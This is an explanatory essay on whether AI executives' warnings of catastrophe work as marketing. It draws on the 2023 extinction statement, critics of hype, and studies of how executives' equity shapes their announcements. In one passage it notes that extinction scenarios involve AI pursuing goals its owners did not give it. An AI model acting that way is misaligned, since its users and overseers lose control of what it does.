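# Why AI executives might describe their products as catastrophic or all-powerful, with Sam Altman as a case

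## The charge that AI companies promote their products by warning about them

Executives of artificial intelligence (AI) companies often describe their products as extraordinarily powerful, and often as extraordinarily dangerous. Critics say these warnings are a form of advertising.

A power claim is a statement that an AI product is, or soon will be, extraordinarily capable. The AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer made one in February 2026, writing that AI could now create self-improving systems and that one of the newest models "was making intelligent decisions". A danger claim is a statement that an AI product could cause severe harm, up to human extinction. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column reported in 2024 that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put the chance that AI could destroy humanity at 10% to 25%.

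Most claims that AI is dangerous also imply that it is powerful, because software that can't do much couldn't cause a catastrophe. When Amodei warned in spring 2026 that AI could cause a "serious employment crisis", employers could also take this to mean that the software would soon do their employees' work. Sam Altman, who runs the rival company OpenAI, called this "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026).

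Hype is a claim that goes beyond the speaker's evidence and benefits the speaker if people believe it. The speaker need not be lying, and the claim may turn out to be true.

### OpenAI and its owners

Much of the argument has centred on OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, and on Altman, its chief executive. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes an unusual arrangement. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary. On October 28, 2025, OpenAI announced a restructuring that made this subsidiary a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, which has ordinary shareholders but must also advance a stated mission. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the Group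 and can replace them at any time, although it held only 26% of the company when the restructuring closed. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and other investors and current and former employees held the remaining 47%. Altman sits on the Foundation's board with seven directors whom OpenAI describes as independent.

Those percentages are equity, which is ownership of part of a company, usually as shares or options to buy shares. A valuation is the price of a whole company implied by what investors pay for part of it. OpenAI put the Foundation's 26% at about $130 billion, which implies a valuation of $500 billion. By March 2026 the valuation was $852 billion, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, company behind ChatGPT, files for IPO* (2026). A 1% stake would have risen from $5 billion to about $8.5 billion in five months, ignoring dilution from new shares. The owner has to sell the shares to turn that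 gain into cash, and an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the general public, makes buyers much easier to find. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had filed for an IPO.

The price investors will pay for shares depends on what they expect the company to become, so anyone with equity gains when those expectations rise. This argument is harder to apply to Altman, who took no equity in the restructured company, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

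### From careless critics to calculating sellers

The charge grew out of a complaint about critics. In 2021 the technology scholar Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats and inflates the seller's own claims. Vinsel described it as "taking press releases from startups and covering them with hellscapes", a phrase the writer Cory Doctorow quotes in Pluralistic's *The real AI fight*.

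*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI systems that attempt impossible tasks, gives an example of the damage. In 2021 Senator Jeff Merkley worried that emotion-recognition software would let governments spot dissidents in public with great accuracy. But people don't show emotions on their faces in any uniform way, so there is good reason to doubt that the software can do this at all. A law based on this worry might stop police from using the software at protests. But it would leave job applicants exposed to the same unreliable software in hiring and lend official support to the manufacturers' claim that the product works.

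In Vinsel's version, the critic helps the seller by accident. Brian Merchant, a technology columnist, accused the sellers themselves of using fear to promote their products in *Afraid of AI?* (Los Angeles Times, March 2023). Merchant asked why a chief executive would keep telling the public how worrying the company's own product was, and answered that "apocalyptic doomsaying" served the marketing strategy. On Merchant's account, warnings that would drive customers away from most firms would not hurt OpenAI, because it was selling fearsome power. Merchant also cited an example of criti-hype from a politician, Senator Christopher Murphy, who had just tweeted falsely that ChatGPT "taught itself to do advanced chemistry".

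Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes about media coverage of technology, made the same accusation that spring in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*. Weiss-Blatt called the practice "AI Panic Marketing" and used Altman as the first example. The accusation drew on an argument that the journalist Joseph Bernstein had made about Facebook. Bernstein argued that people who warned the site could persuade anyone of anything were describing exactly what an advertiser would want to buy.

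*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) makes a more academic version of the charge. It defines "deep hype" as the promise that AI will transform civilisation at some vague later date. Nobody can check that promise yet, and investment continues in the meantime, whereas ordinary hype tends to collapse when the product arrives and disappoints. This explains why the dispute is so hard to settle. But the paper is a theoretical reading of statements by AI leaders, and it starts from the view that their promises are inflated. A correct long-range forecast would be just as hard to check in its early years.

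### The extinction statement of May 2023

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a 22-word statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed it. *Statement on AI Risk* lists Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, among the signatories. *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post announcing the release, noted that Meta's executives had not signed.

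Many of the signatories did not run AI companies. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, had quit Google earlier that year to speak freely about AI's dangers. Signatories from other fields included the environmental writer Bill McKibben, the climate scientist Alan Robock and the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe.

The organisers wanted to make such worries easier to voice and to show how many experts shared them. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the statement a "coming out" for some industry leaders and said many people in the field held such concerns privately. In the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, he compared the moment to the years before COVID-19, when the public gave pandemics little thought.

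The sentence included no specific request. Two months earlier, Elon Musk and many AI researchers had signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but the executives of the major AI companies had not. Natasha Lomas of the news site TechCrunch pointed to this contrast in remarks that Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) reported the next day. Lomas wrote that executives who were happy to band together over extinction were far more reluctant to meet about harms their tools were already visibly causing.

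Other critics replied just as fast, but their accusations differed. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, said in Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’* that the warning looked like "a media stunt". Bender thought it helped the companies by making their technology seem far more effective than it was and by drawing attention away from exploited labour, surveillance and the theft of creative work. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, focused on the diversion, which Luccioni thought kept the public from asking about consent for the use of data and the legality of the systems. In Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*, Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute used a phrase that covers both complaints: "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm".

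Inflating a product and distracting from its faults are separate accusations, and each needs its own proof. A company could steer lawmakers away from copyright without selling more subscriptions, for example. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz raised a third possibility, that the campaign might be connected to the executives' own calls for regulation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023). Social media companies had earlier asked for rules and then had a say as lawmakers wrote them.

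Some replies disputed the claim itself. The retired nuclear scientist Cheryl Rofer called it "BS". An AGI researcher writing in The Conversation argued that ChatGPT was nowhere near superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work), and that the catastrophe scenarios wrongly equate intelligence with unlimited power: "If this was true, more scientists would be billionaires." Hendrycks responded to the complaint about distraction by saying it would be reckless either to attend only to present harms or to ignore them.

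The critics' evidence that week was circumstantial. They pointed to who stood to gain and what the companies had declined to do, but none of those quoted had a document or a witness showing that an executive signed in order to sell something. McKibben also signed, and he had no model to promote, which counts against the crudest form of the charge. It doesn't clear the executives, because a fear that other people hold for good reasons can still benefit their companies.

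Critics were still making this charge in 2026. In April, Kayser-Bril compared AI companies to the cigarette makers of 1953, who responded to unwelcome findings by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argued that the AI industry instead floods the debate with future risks (*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, 2026). In May, Bender told the BBC that the latest warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

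Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described the bind this puts executives in. When they say today's AI will transform people's lives, people judge the claim by their own experience and are unmoved, but when they say future AI could be far more powerful, people ask why the company is racing to build it. If nearly anything an executive could say would sound suspicious, people's suspicion is poor evidence of bad faith.

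### Four questions that the debate runs together

Does the executive have an incentive to make the claim? Did that incentive change what the executive said? Does the executive believe the claim? Is it true?

Suppose a roofer inspects a house and tells the owner that the roof won't last the winter. Roofers earn money from new roofs, so the incentive is plain. It may have changed nothing, if this roofer would say the same about a cousin's roof and fix it for free. Or it may have changed a good deal without any lying, because someone who replaces roofs for a living can come to see rot everywhere. An honest roofer can mistake an old stain for a leak. A crook who never went up the ladder can be right by luck. An owner who discovers that the roofer works on commission has learned something about how far to trust the roofer's word, and nothing about the beams. If the beams do turn out to be rotten,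 that won't show that the roofer was honest. (There is one trivial link. With no incentive at all, there was nothing to bend the verdict, but the verdict may still be insincere for some other reason, or simply wrong.)

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, separated these questions better than most in an essay for Undark after the statement appeared. Calo knew many of the signatories and thought most of them "genuinely concerned", but also thought that "doomsaying is great marketing", that market forces had almost certainly helped to motivate the statement, and that the risk of the scenarios coming true was low. These positions are consistent, but the claim about motive is the weakest. Calo supports it by showing how the industry would benefit, which establishes an incentive but not whether that incentive influenced the statement.

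Other critics confuse whether executives believe their warnings with whether the warnings are true. Merchant argued that people who truly feared their product would not put it into a search engine that billions can use. That is a fair point about belief, and Altman had a reply, which was that early release lets the company make its mistakes "while the stakes are fairly low". Settling that disagreement would not show whether the product is dangerous. Doctorow makes the reverse inference. He judges that language models will not become superintelligent and concludes that talk of superintelligence is a "self-serving marketing claim". But false claims are often honest mistakes. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff called the warnings "a form of bluffing", then told Popular Science that most of the signatories "mean well".

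Altman and McKibben signed the same 22-word statement, so Altman's stake in selling AI did not make what he declared that day any different from what McKibben declared. That stake could still have affected Altman's decision to sign, and his choice of a statement that committed OpenAI to nothing.

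## How share ownership changes what chief executives announce

It is hard to tell from AI companies whether owning shares changes what a chief executive says. There are few such companies, and the two central to the argument, OpenAI and Anthropic, grew as private companies. Economists have learned more from listed companies, which number in the thousands and make announcements all year. US law also requires their executives to report the shares they receive and sell.

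If chief executives sell more shares in months with a lot of good news, that is only weak evidence that they time the news to suit their sales. The news may have caused the sales, as when a drug company wins approval for a treatment, the share price jumps, and the chief executive sells. A boom across the whole industry might also produce both the good news and the selling. The comparison can also hide real manipulation, because an executive who suddenly needs cash for a divorce, for example, sells without having had time to line up any announcements. These sales make the link look weaker than it is.

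### Sale dates fixed years in advance

*Strategic News Releases in Equity Vesting Months* (Edmans, Goncalves-Pinto and colleagues, 2018) avoids this problem by using vesting dates, when shares granted earlier become the executive's to keep or sell. In April 2004, for example, Toys "R" Us gave its chief executive, John Eyler, 20,000 shares, half of which would vest on April 1, 2006 and the rest a year later. Nobody setting those dates could have known what the company would have to announce in April 2006.

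Chief executives tend to sell shares soon after they vest, because they already have too much of their wealth in one company. They sold some in 57% of the months in which shares vested. Vesting therefore gives them a reason to sell that is unrelated to that month's news. If good news is still more common in those months, the planned sale is the likely cause.

Edmans and colleagues applied this to 337,547 news releases that US companies issued between 2002 and 2011. They separated discretionary releases, whose timing the chief executive can probably control (such as product launches, new clients and conferences), from releases with a more or less fixed date (such as earnings announcements and annual meetings). They estimated that vesting raises the chance that the chief executive sells shares that month by about 11 percentage points, after adjusting for other influences. They also estimated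 that in months when vesting leads the chief executive to sell, companies issue 0.57 more discretionary releases, or 20% more than the average of 2.79 a month. The number of fixed-date releases didn't change.

Edmans and colleagues scored each release by counting positive and negative words. They found more positive releases in vesting months, but no more neutral or negative ones. They also found fewer discretionary releases in the month before vesting and the month after, as one would expect if executives were holding some news back and bringing other news forward.

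The increase in news when executives' equity vests is unlikely to be just a result of earnings season. About 40% of vesting dates fall in the first quarter, when most companies also report their annual results, but the study's estimates adjust for the calendar month and for earnings announcements. The increase disappeared when the researchers pretended that each vesting date fell six months later than it really did. It also disappeared in months when executives gained nothing worth selling, because the only equity vesting was stock options they couldn't yet exercise at a profit.

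After a discretionary release in a vesting month, the share price rose by 0.40% more than the market over 16 days. By 31 days the gain had shrunk to 0.25%. Half of the first sales by chief executives came within five trading days of the release. A 0.40% rise is worth $21,040 on the average $5.26 million of shares and options vesting each year. That figure assumes an extra release in every vesting month, which is more releases than the study found, but the tactic is legal and costs the executive almost nothing.

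### How large the effect is

In slides for a conference in October 2014, Øyvind Norli of BI Norwegian Business School called the key results of an early draft of *Strategic News Releases in Equity Vesting Months* convincing but questioned whether they mattered. The draft reported 2% more discretionary news in vesting months than in other months, which Norli calculated was one extra release every 35 vesting months. If half of those extra releases had been brought forward, which Norli thought harmless, a chief executive delayed one release every 70 vesting months.

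The published 20% is much larger than the 2% mostly because the two percentages measure different things. The 2% compares all vesting months with all other months, including the many vesting months in which the chief executive would have sold anyway or didn't sell at all. The 20% applies only where vesting causes the sale. Multiplying the two published estimates (0.11 × 0.57) gives about 0.06 extra releases per vesting month, which is again roughly 2% of the monthly average. That is one extra release for every 16 vesting months, or one every six or seven years for the typical chief executive in the sample, who had 2.4 vesting months a year.

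Edmans addressed the complaint about size when he discussed the draft with Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine. He said the effect was plausible precisely because it was "not so large that it would ring alarm bells" with regulators or the board. That seems right, but if the practice survives because it is too small to notice, it is weak support for the idea that executives get away with enormous distortions for the same reason.

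Norli also objected that investors can look up when an executive's shares vest, so they should expect cheerful news that month and discount it. They don't seem to, since prices rose more after discretionary releases in vesting months (0.40%) than in other months (0.29%). Edmans and colleagues also found no sign that investors were warier of chief executives who had put out unusually many releases around vesting in the previous year. They point out that vesting schedules are in the footnotes of regulatory filings, and that an announcement can lift a share price just by drawing attention to the company. Traders may also have little reason to correct the price, because betting on it falling back between day 16 and day 31 would make only about 0.15% before costs.

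Norli also offered an innocent explanation, that executives who are about to sell release all their news first to avoid accusations of insider trading. The published results count against this, because executives with that motive would release bad news as well as good.

### When the executive wants a lower price

An executive who is about to receive stock options has the opposite incentive. An option is a right to buy shares later at a fixed price, called the strike price, which is usually the market price on the day of the grant. Options on 100,000 shares with a strike price of $100 are worth $2 million if the shares later reach $120. If the price had dipped by 2.24% just before the grant, the strike price would have been $97.76 and the gain $2.224 million.

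Timothy Quigley, Scott Graffin, Tim Hubbard and Andrew Ward (2019) looked for this in 1,753 option grants to 659 chief executives of large US companies between 2009 and 2013. They scored the tone of the 49,436 press releases the companies issued in the year before each grant. According to White's article *Andrew Ward*, from Lehigh University, where Ward teaches, the companies released more negative news just before the grants than at any other time of the year. Share prices dipped by as much as 2.24% before the grants. Chief executives who were underpaid relative to their peers were more likely to benefit from these dips.

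Ward said that only a minority of companies were doing it, and some of the numbers are less striking than they first appear. About 55% of the chief executives saw their shares do worse than expected in the 45 trading days before a grant, but close to half would have if prices had moved at random. Yermack found in 1997 that boards tended to grant options shortly before good news came out, so in some cases the board may have picked a moment when the price was low, without the chief executive having talked it down. The gloomier press releases are better evidence than the prices, because a board's choice of date does not so easily explain them.

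Owning equity can push an executive's statements in either direction. An executive wants a high share price before selling shares and a low one before receiving options, and can do both within a year. A critic who knows only that the executive has a stake can therefore explain a cheerful announcement as an attempt to raise the price before a sale, and a gloomy one as an attempt to lower it before a grant. To test either explanation, the critic needs to know the dates of the sales and grants.

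### Changing the tone instead of the timing

An executive who can't choose when to make an announcement may still be able to choose its wording, but the evidence on wording is more mixed. Tama-Sweet (2009), in *Do managers alter the tone of their earnings announcements*, examined 17,211 quarterly earnings releases from 1998 to 2006. On average, the tone was no more negative before option grants and no more positive before executives exercised their options. Either change would have suggested that executives were adjusting the wording for their own benefit.

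Tama-Sweet did find a pattern after dividing the companies by their risk of being sued. Before executives exercised options, releases became more optimistic at low-risk companies and less optimistic at high-risk ones. When executives adjusted the tone, they gained about $16,300 on average. A result that appears only after splitting the sample deserves less weight than one that holds overall, though Tama-Sweet had predicted that litigation would matter. The result also fits with what Edmans and colleagues found. An earnings release comes out on a fairly fixed date and contains the company's actual numbers, so executives have less control over its timing and content than they do with a product announcement.

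Evidence from actual share sales is more troubling. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Company Managers Use Investor Conferences to Hype Their Stocks* describes a study by Brian Bushee, Daniel Taylor and Christina Zhu of more than 122,000 company presentations at investor conferences between 2008 and 2016. Companies put out more news, and more positive news, in the days before a conference, especially when insiders were selling. The share price then fell back, and the insiders who had sold avoided losses averaging about $208,000. That is ten times the gain in the vesting study, but these insiders chose when to sell, so some may have taken advantage of a high price they had done nothing to create.

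In *Mixed Messages*, Tabatabaei (2025) compared the tone of each company's earnings release with that of its conference call about the same results. When the two clashed, the share price drifted down over about the next two months, and insiders sold more in the first week. Top executives made their extra sales under trading plans they had set up in advance. Such a plan is supposed to protect an executive from accusations of insider trading, but the executive also knows from it when a high share price will be useful.

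Pay that relies heavily on options may strengthen the temptation to exaggerate, because executives gain from a large rise in the share price but lose no more from a large fall than from a small one. *The Dark Side of Market Feedback* (2021) reports that chief executives with this kind of pay were more likely to inflate their tone after their industry's shares had done well. They then exercised more options and sold more shares before prices fell back. If this holds generally, investors should be most wary of what such executives say during a boom.

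### AI talk after ChatGPT

The closest evidence to the charge against AI executives concerns AI washing, which means exaggerating a company's investment in AI. *AI Washing* (Li, 2025) compared what 721 US companies said about AI on earnings calls between 2016 and mid-2024 with the share of their jobs that involved AI. Companies that talked more about AI did employ more AI specialists, but mainly because large, rich companies do more of both. When a company increased its talk about AI, it did not hire more specialists over the next two years, although before 2019 it generally had.

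Li then looked at the executives' own incentives using delta, which measures how much a chief executive's wealth changes when the share price moves by 1%. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 suddenly made AI talk more valuable to everyone, so Li compared how companies in the top and bottom fifths for delta responded. The high-delta companies increased their AI talk by about 0.9 standard deviations more than the low-delta ones. The difference in AI jobs was under 0.1 and not reliably different from zero. Before ChatGPT, the gap between talk and jobs had changed similarly in both groups, which makes it less likely that the groups were already diverging.

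This is good evidence that executives with more to gain talked more, but it is weaker than the vesting study because no schedule drawn up years earlier decided which executives would have a high delta. Executives with large stakes may differ in other ways. For example, they may be more enthusiastic about new technology, and ChatGPT might have excited them more even if they had owned nothing. The data also stop in mid-2024, so a company that talked in 2023 and hired in 2025 would look like one that only talked.

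Investors rewarded the talk for a while. Li's later poster on *AI Washing* reports that each standard deviation of extra talk came with a gain of about 0.2% in the three days around an earnings call, and that the gain reversed within a year. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026), which covers listed Chinese companies from 2018 to 2025, found the same rise and fall among those that exaggerated most. Long-term institutional investors in those companies spotted the exaggeration and sold, while short-term investors bought.

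Li's poster also reports that companies sharply increased their AI talk on earnings calls in the week before a share offering, without hiring more AI staff. Investors reacted about seven times as strongly to this talk as to AI talk at other times. In an offering, the company itself sells the shares, so even a chief executive who owns no shares has a reason to talk up AI. Again, though, cause and effect are unclear, because a company with an exciting AI project might choose that moment to raise money.

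Rivalry is another reason to exaggerate. Ju (2025), in *Caught up in the AI rat race*, found that companies overstated their AI investment more when their competitors were spending heavily on research. To test whether rivals' spending caused this, Ju used tax credits in other states, which encourage rivals there to spend more but don't directly affect the company itself. The effect was modest and appeared among both the leaders and the laggards in AI. Ju concedes that the data can't show what the companies intended. According to a later abstract of the paper, the effect disappears when companies are very worried about giving away secrets. AI developers face fierce competition but also guard their methods closely, so it isn't clear whether rivalry would lead them to exaggerate.

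### What carries over to private AI companies

A startup selling shares in its next funding round has the same basic incentive as a chief executive selling newly vested shares. Li's result on share offerings is probably the most relevant to OpenAI and Anthropic, which have had to raise money repeatedly.

Much of the other evidence applies poorly to private AI companies. Li deliberately excluded technology companies from the sample to study businesses that use AI rather than sell it. The vesting study depends on executives being able to sell shares within days of an announcement. Shares in a private company don't trade every day, so a price rise that fades within a month is worth much less to their owners. The buyers are also different. In Li's data, funds that specialise in AI held back from companies whose talk wasn't matched by hiring, and investors who put billions into a private AI company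 can usually ask for much more information than an earnings call provides. However, a private company has few outside shareholders who could sue over an optimistic announcement, and Tama-Sweet's results suggest that the threat of lawsuits restrains executives' language.

The studies also measure something narrower than hype. Edmans and colleagues show that equity affects when companies release good news, but a chief executive who moves a product launch from May to June has not said anything false about the product. The work on tone shows that equity sometimes affects how cheerful the wording is. Only the research on AI washing compares what companies said with what they did, and even there, talking about AI without hiring for it is an imperfect sign of exaggeration.

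None of these studies shows that equity leads executives to warn of catastrophe, and the vesting study is, if anything, evidence against it. Executives who were about to sell did not release more negative news, and a statement that a company's product might kill everyone would almost certainly score as negative in a count of positive and negative words. Taken at face value, the finding predicts more claims of power before a sale but no increase in claims of danger. Critics such as Merchant would answer that frightening statements about AI work as good news. That may be so, but it is a further assumption about how investors react, which research on ordinary companies can't support.

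One could test the assumption by checking whether danger claims cluster before executives sell shares or companies raise money, and whether valuations rise afterwards. For private companies, outsiders rarely know when an executive's shares vest or when the executive sells. Once a company goes public, its senior executives have to report their grants and sales. The method will be less useful for Altman, who took no shares in the restructured OpenAI and so has no vesting dates there to check.

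## How claims of power and danger bring in money, and what they cost

AI companies depend on investors to buy shares, businesses to pay for subscriptions, recruits to turn down other jobs, and journalists to supply free publicity. Warning that a product might kill everyone works as advertising only if it makes at least one of these groups more willing to support the company.

### Investors

An investor who hears that AI will soon do most office work, or that it might escape human control, may conclude that the company building it could one day earn an enormous amount. An investor who concludes this will pay more for the shares, even if they don't think the outcome is likely.

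As an invented example, suppose a company will be worth $200 billion if AI turns out to be an ordinary useful technology, and $20 trillion if it takes over much of the world's work. An investor who gives the second case a 5% chance values the company at 0.95 × $200 billion + 0.05 × $20 trillion, or $1.19 trillion. Raising that chance to 10% increases the value to $2.18 trillion, with no change in the company's products or customers.

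A risk of extinction barely lowers this price if it is unrelated to how well the company does. If everyone dies, bonds and farmland pay nothing either, so a 2% risk of extinction makes every investment 2% less likely to pay and gives the investor no reason to prefer a different one. The price might still fall to about $1.17 trillion, because the investor could spend the money now instead of investing it.

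Government restrictions on AI hurt more, because they don't reduce the value of bonds and farmland. If the investor expects new rules to cut the large case by 15%, to $17 trillion, the company is worth $1.04 trillion.

The argument about extinction has a weakness, though, because the danger that executives describe comes from very powerful AI and so falls mainly on the futures in which the company would otherwise have made its fortune. Suppose a fifth of the large cases end in extinction. Out of 100 possible futures, 95 are then ordinary, four are hugely profitable, and one ends in extinction. Averaged over the 99 futures that investors survive, the company is worth $1 trillion, so this kind of extinction risk lowers the company's value slightly more than the restrictions did.

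A warning can still raise the price if it also convinces the investor that the large case is more likely:

| What the investor believes | Value of the company |
| --- | --- |
| 5% chance of the large case | $1.19 trillion |
| 5%, and restrictions cut the large case by 15% | $1.04 trillion |
| 5%, and a fifth of the large cases end in extinction | $1.00 trillion |
| 10% chance of the large case | $2.18 trillion |
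| 10%, and restrictions cut the large case by 15% | $1.88 trillion |
| 10%, and a fifth of the large cases end in extinction | $1.82 trillion |

Restrictions would have to cut the value of the large case roughly in half to cancel the gain from raising the investor's estimate from 5% to 10%. People disagree about whether executives' calls for regulation lead to rules that strict. The example leaves out investors' dislike of risk and the long wait for profits, which would lower every figure. It also assumes that investors treat a warning as evidence of power, which critics need to prove.

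### How much of OpenAI's price depends on the future

OpenAI's finances also depend heavily on what investors expect. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Scaling AI for everyone* that it had $110 billion of new investment at a "pre-money" valuation of $730 billion, meaning the company's value before the new money was added. The round grew to $122 billion, which brought the valuation to $852 billion in March. In November, OpenAI closed the first $11 billion of another round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). That round had reached $15 billion by November 12, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026).

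OpenAI ended September with revenue running at $50 billion a year, up 77% from a year earlier, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. At the reported $1.25 trillion valuation, investors in November were paying 25 times annual revenue for a company that loses money. OpenAI took in $13 billion and spent $34 billion in 2025, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) put its expected cash burn at $45 billion for 2026 and $40 billion for 2027.

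Estimates of what OpenAI has promised to spend vary widely. In a letter to Altman in January, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) put its commitments at roughly $1.4 trillion over eight years, when its revenue was running at $20 billion a year. Deutscher cites a July report of more than $665 billion in commitments for chips and data centres. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that the spending on computing power in OpenAI's plan for investors rose from about $600 billion in February to $856 billion in July. Whichever figure is right, OpenAI can't pay without revenue it doesn't yet have or money from people who expect that revenue. Warren quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI needs "near-constant fundraising" to survive, which would become a serious problem if investors lost enthusiasm for AI.

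Some of that enthusiasm faded in the autumn. Reuters reported that OpenAI had first sought to raise up to $30 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Selling $30 billion of new shares at that valuation would have given the buyers 2% of the company. At $1.25 trillion it gives them 2.4%, so OpenAI can still raise the money without giving up much more of the company. Existing shareholders lose more, because their holdings are worth a sixth less than they would have been at the higher valuation.

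All this gives OpenAI's executives a strong incentive to keep expectations high, whether or not they own shares. But the largest investors don't have to rely on what executives say. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in the spring round, and $35 billion of that depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Amazon also signed a strategic partnership with OpenAI. Nvidia invested $30 billion and supplies OpenAI with computing power. Such companies may invest partly to win OpenAI's business. The funding figures show that OpenAI needs people to believe in its future, but not that talk of catastrophe produced any of that belief.

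### Business customers

Michael Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That's still a savvy sales pitch*, explained how a warning about AI could help persuade businesses to buy it. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, was responding to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic with a widely read post. Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Serazio replied that a real warning can also be an advertisement, "intentional or not", because if AI can "wipe out civilization", it can "surely handle some work emails".

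A dangerous product isn't necessarily a useful one. Nerve gas can kill many people, but it has no use in an office. Buyers who assume that a dangerous AI must also be useful will sign up, or at least worry about rivals signing up first. But the extinction scenarios usually involve software that pursues goals its owners didn't give it, which is one of the worst qualities an assistant could have. A careful buyer might conclude that the product is clever but untrustworthy, and keep it away from the company's accounts.

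The inference works better when the danger and the usefulness come from the same skill. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a security model, on November 5, 2026. According to Deutscher, the company's engineers had used it to develop 948 exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws) for Linux and to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox. Those results would alarm anyone who runs Linux, but they would also interest a security team that wants to find flaws in its own systems before an attacker does.

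Business customers can also try the product, so they are harder to impress with words. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that growth had slowed in the first half of 2026. Deutscher reports that growth picked up after the company released a better model in June, and that its coding tools and a productivity application also helped. This is what we would expect if customers respond mainly to what the software does.

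Serazio's essay has no data on buyers, but it draws on a study of more than seventy television commercials for AI, in which he found themes such as efficiency and "entrepreneurial empowerment". The commercials he describes promote AI as help with book clubs, children's fan letters and eulogies. If AI companies thought fear sold subscriptions, one might expect their advertising to use it.

### Recruits

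A researcher choosing an employer may hear that AI will be the most important technology in history, and infer both that the work matters and that the shares will be valuable. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across roughly 4,000 people (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*). That came to about 46% of the company's revenue. A grant worth $1.5 million at the $500 billion valuation of October 2025 would be worth $3.75 million at $1.25 trillion, ignoring dilution. A company that pays people this way needs them to believe in its future, because a recruit who thinks the company is overvalued will ask for cash instead.

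Warnings of danger could attract recruits too. Fore notes that OpenAI's job advertisements stress "mission alignment", and someone who fears a catastrophe may want to help prevent it from inside the company. The same fear may also lead people to refuse to join, or to leave, as Coxon did. Nobody outside the companies can say which effect is larger.

### The press

Executives usually praise their products, so journalists report it when one says that the product might end the world. They infer that someone in charge of the technology must know something about its dangers. The extinction statement of 2023 was only one sentence long but got wide coverage. Such coverage reaches investors, customers and recruits, who may give it more weight than an advertisement.

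But the company doesn't control the coverage. Many of those first articles quoted people who called the statement a stunt. Serazio's essay in Fortune used Coxon's and Amodei's warnings as examples of a sales pitch.

### Do warnings make people want a product?

The best-known experiments on this question concern cigarettes and medicines. Steinhart, Carmon and Trope (2013), in *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time*, showed 71 smokers in Israel an advertisement for an unfamiliar brand of cigarettes. Half saw a version that included a health warning. The researchers then offered to sell them packs, telling some that delivery would take a day and others that it would take three months. In a second study, 74 women saw an advertisement for an artificial sweetener, with or without a warning, and could order it either at once or two weeks later. The average orders were:

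| | No warning | Warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cigarettes, delivered within a day | 3.00 packs | 0.75 packs |
| Cigarettes, delivered in three months | 0.87 packs | 5.16 packs |
| Sweetener, ordered at once | 5.50 packages | 0.33 packages |
| Sweetener, ordered two weeks later | 0.80 packages | 2.92 packages |

The warning put people off at first but made the product more attractive after a delay. Steinhart and colleagues explain that distance in time makes people think about the gist of a message rather than its details, so the specific side effect fades while the impression of an honest seller remains. In another of their studies, men who had just seen an advertisement for a hair-loss drug rated it about equally trustworthy with or without a warning. Two weeks later, those who had seen the warning rated its trustworthiness 4.88 out of 7, compared with 3.35 among the others.

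These effects are suspiciously large for such small groups, so they are weak evidence that warning about a distant catastrophe helps sell AI. Each average in the table comes from fewer than 25 people, and the cigarette orders varied so much that a few heavy buyers could account for the 5.16. Heavier and longer exposure to warnings may also have a different effect. Smokers who saw picture warnings every day during a trial were smoking less a month after it ended, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Cigarette warnings with emotional images deter smoking a month after exposure* (2017).

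Cigarette makers also have to print their warnings, whereas AI executives volunteer theirs. Steinhart and colleagues tried to test whether that matters, but most of their participants did not believe that a company would warn them voluntarily. *From Product Disclosure to Brand Trust* tested voluntary disclosure with food products. People who saw a seller disclose one product's drawback trusted another product more than people who saw only praise. They also seemed more willing to buy it, but that difference was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Disclosure built less trust when the drawback was unexpected, so it may do less for AI companies that warn of human extinction, which few people would expect as a product's drawback.

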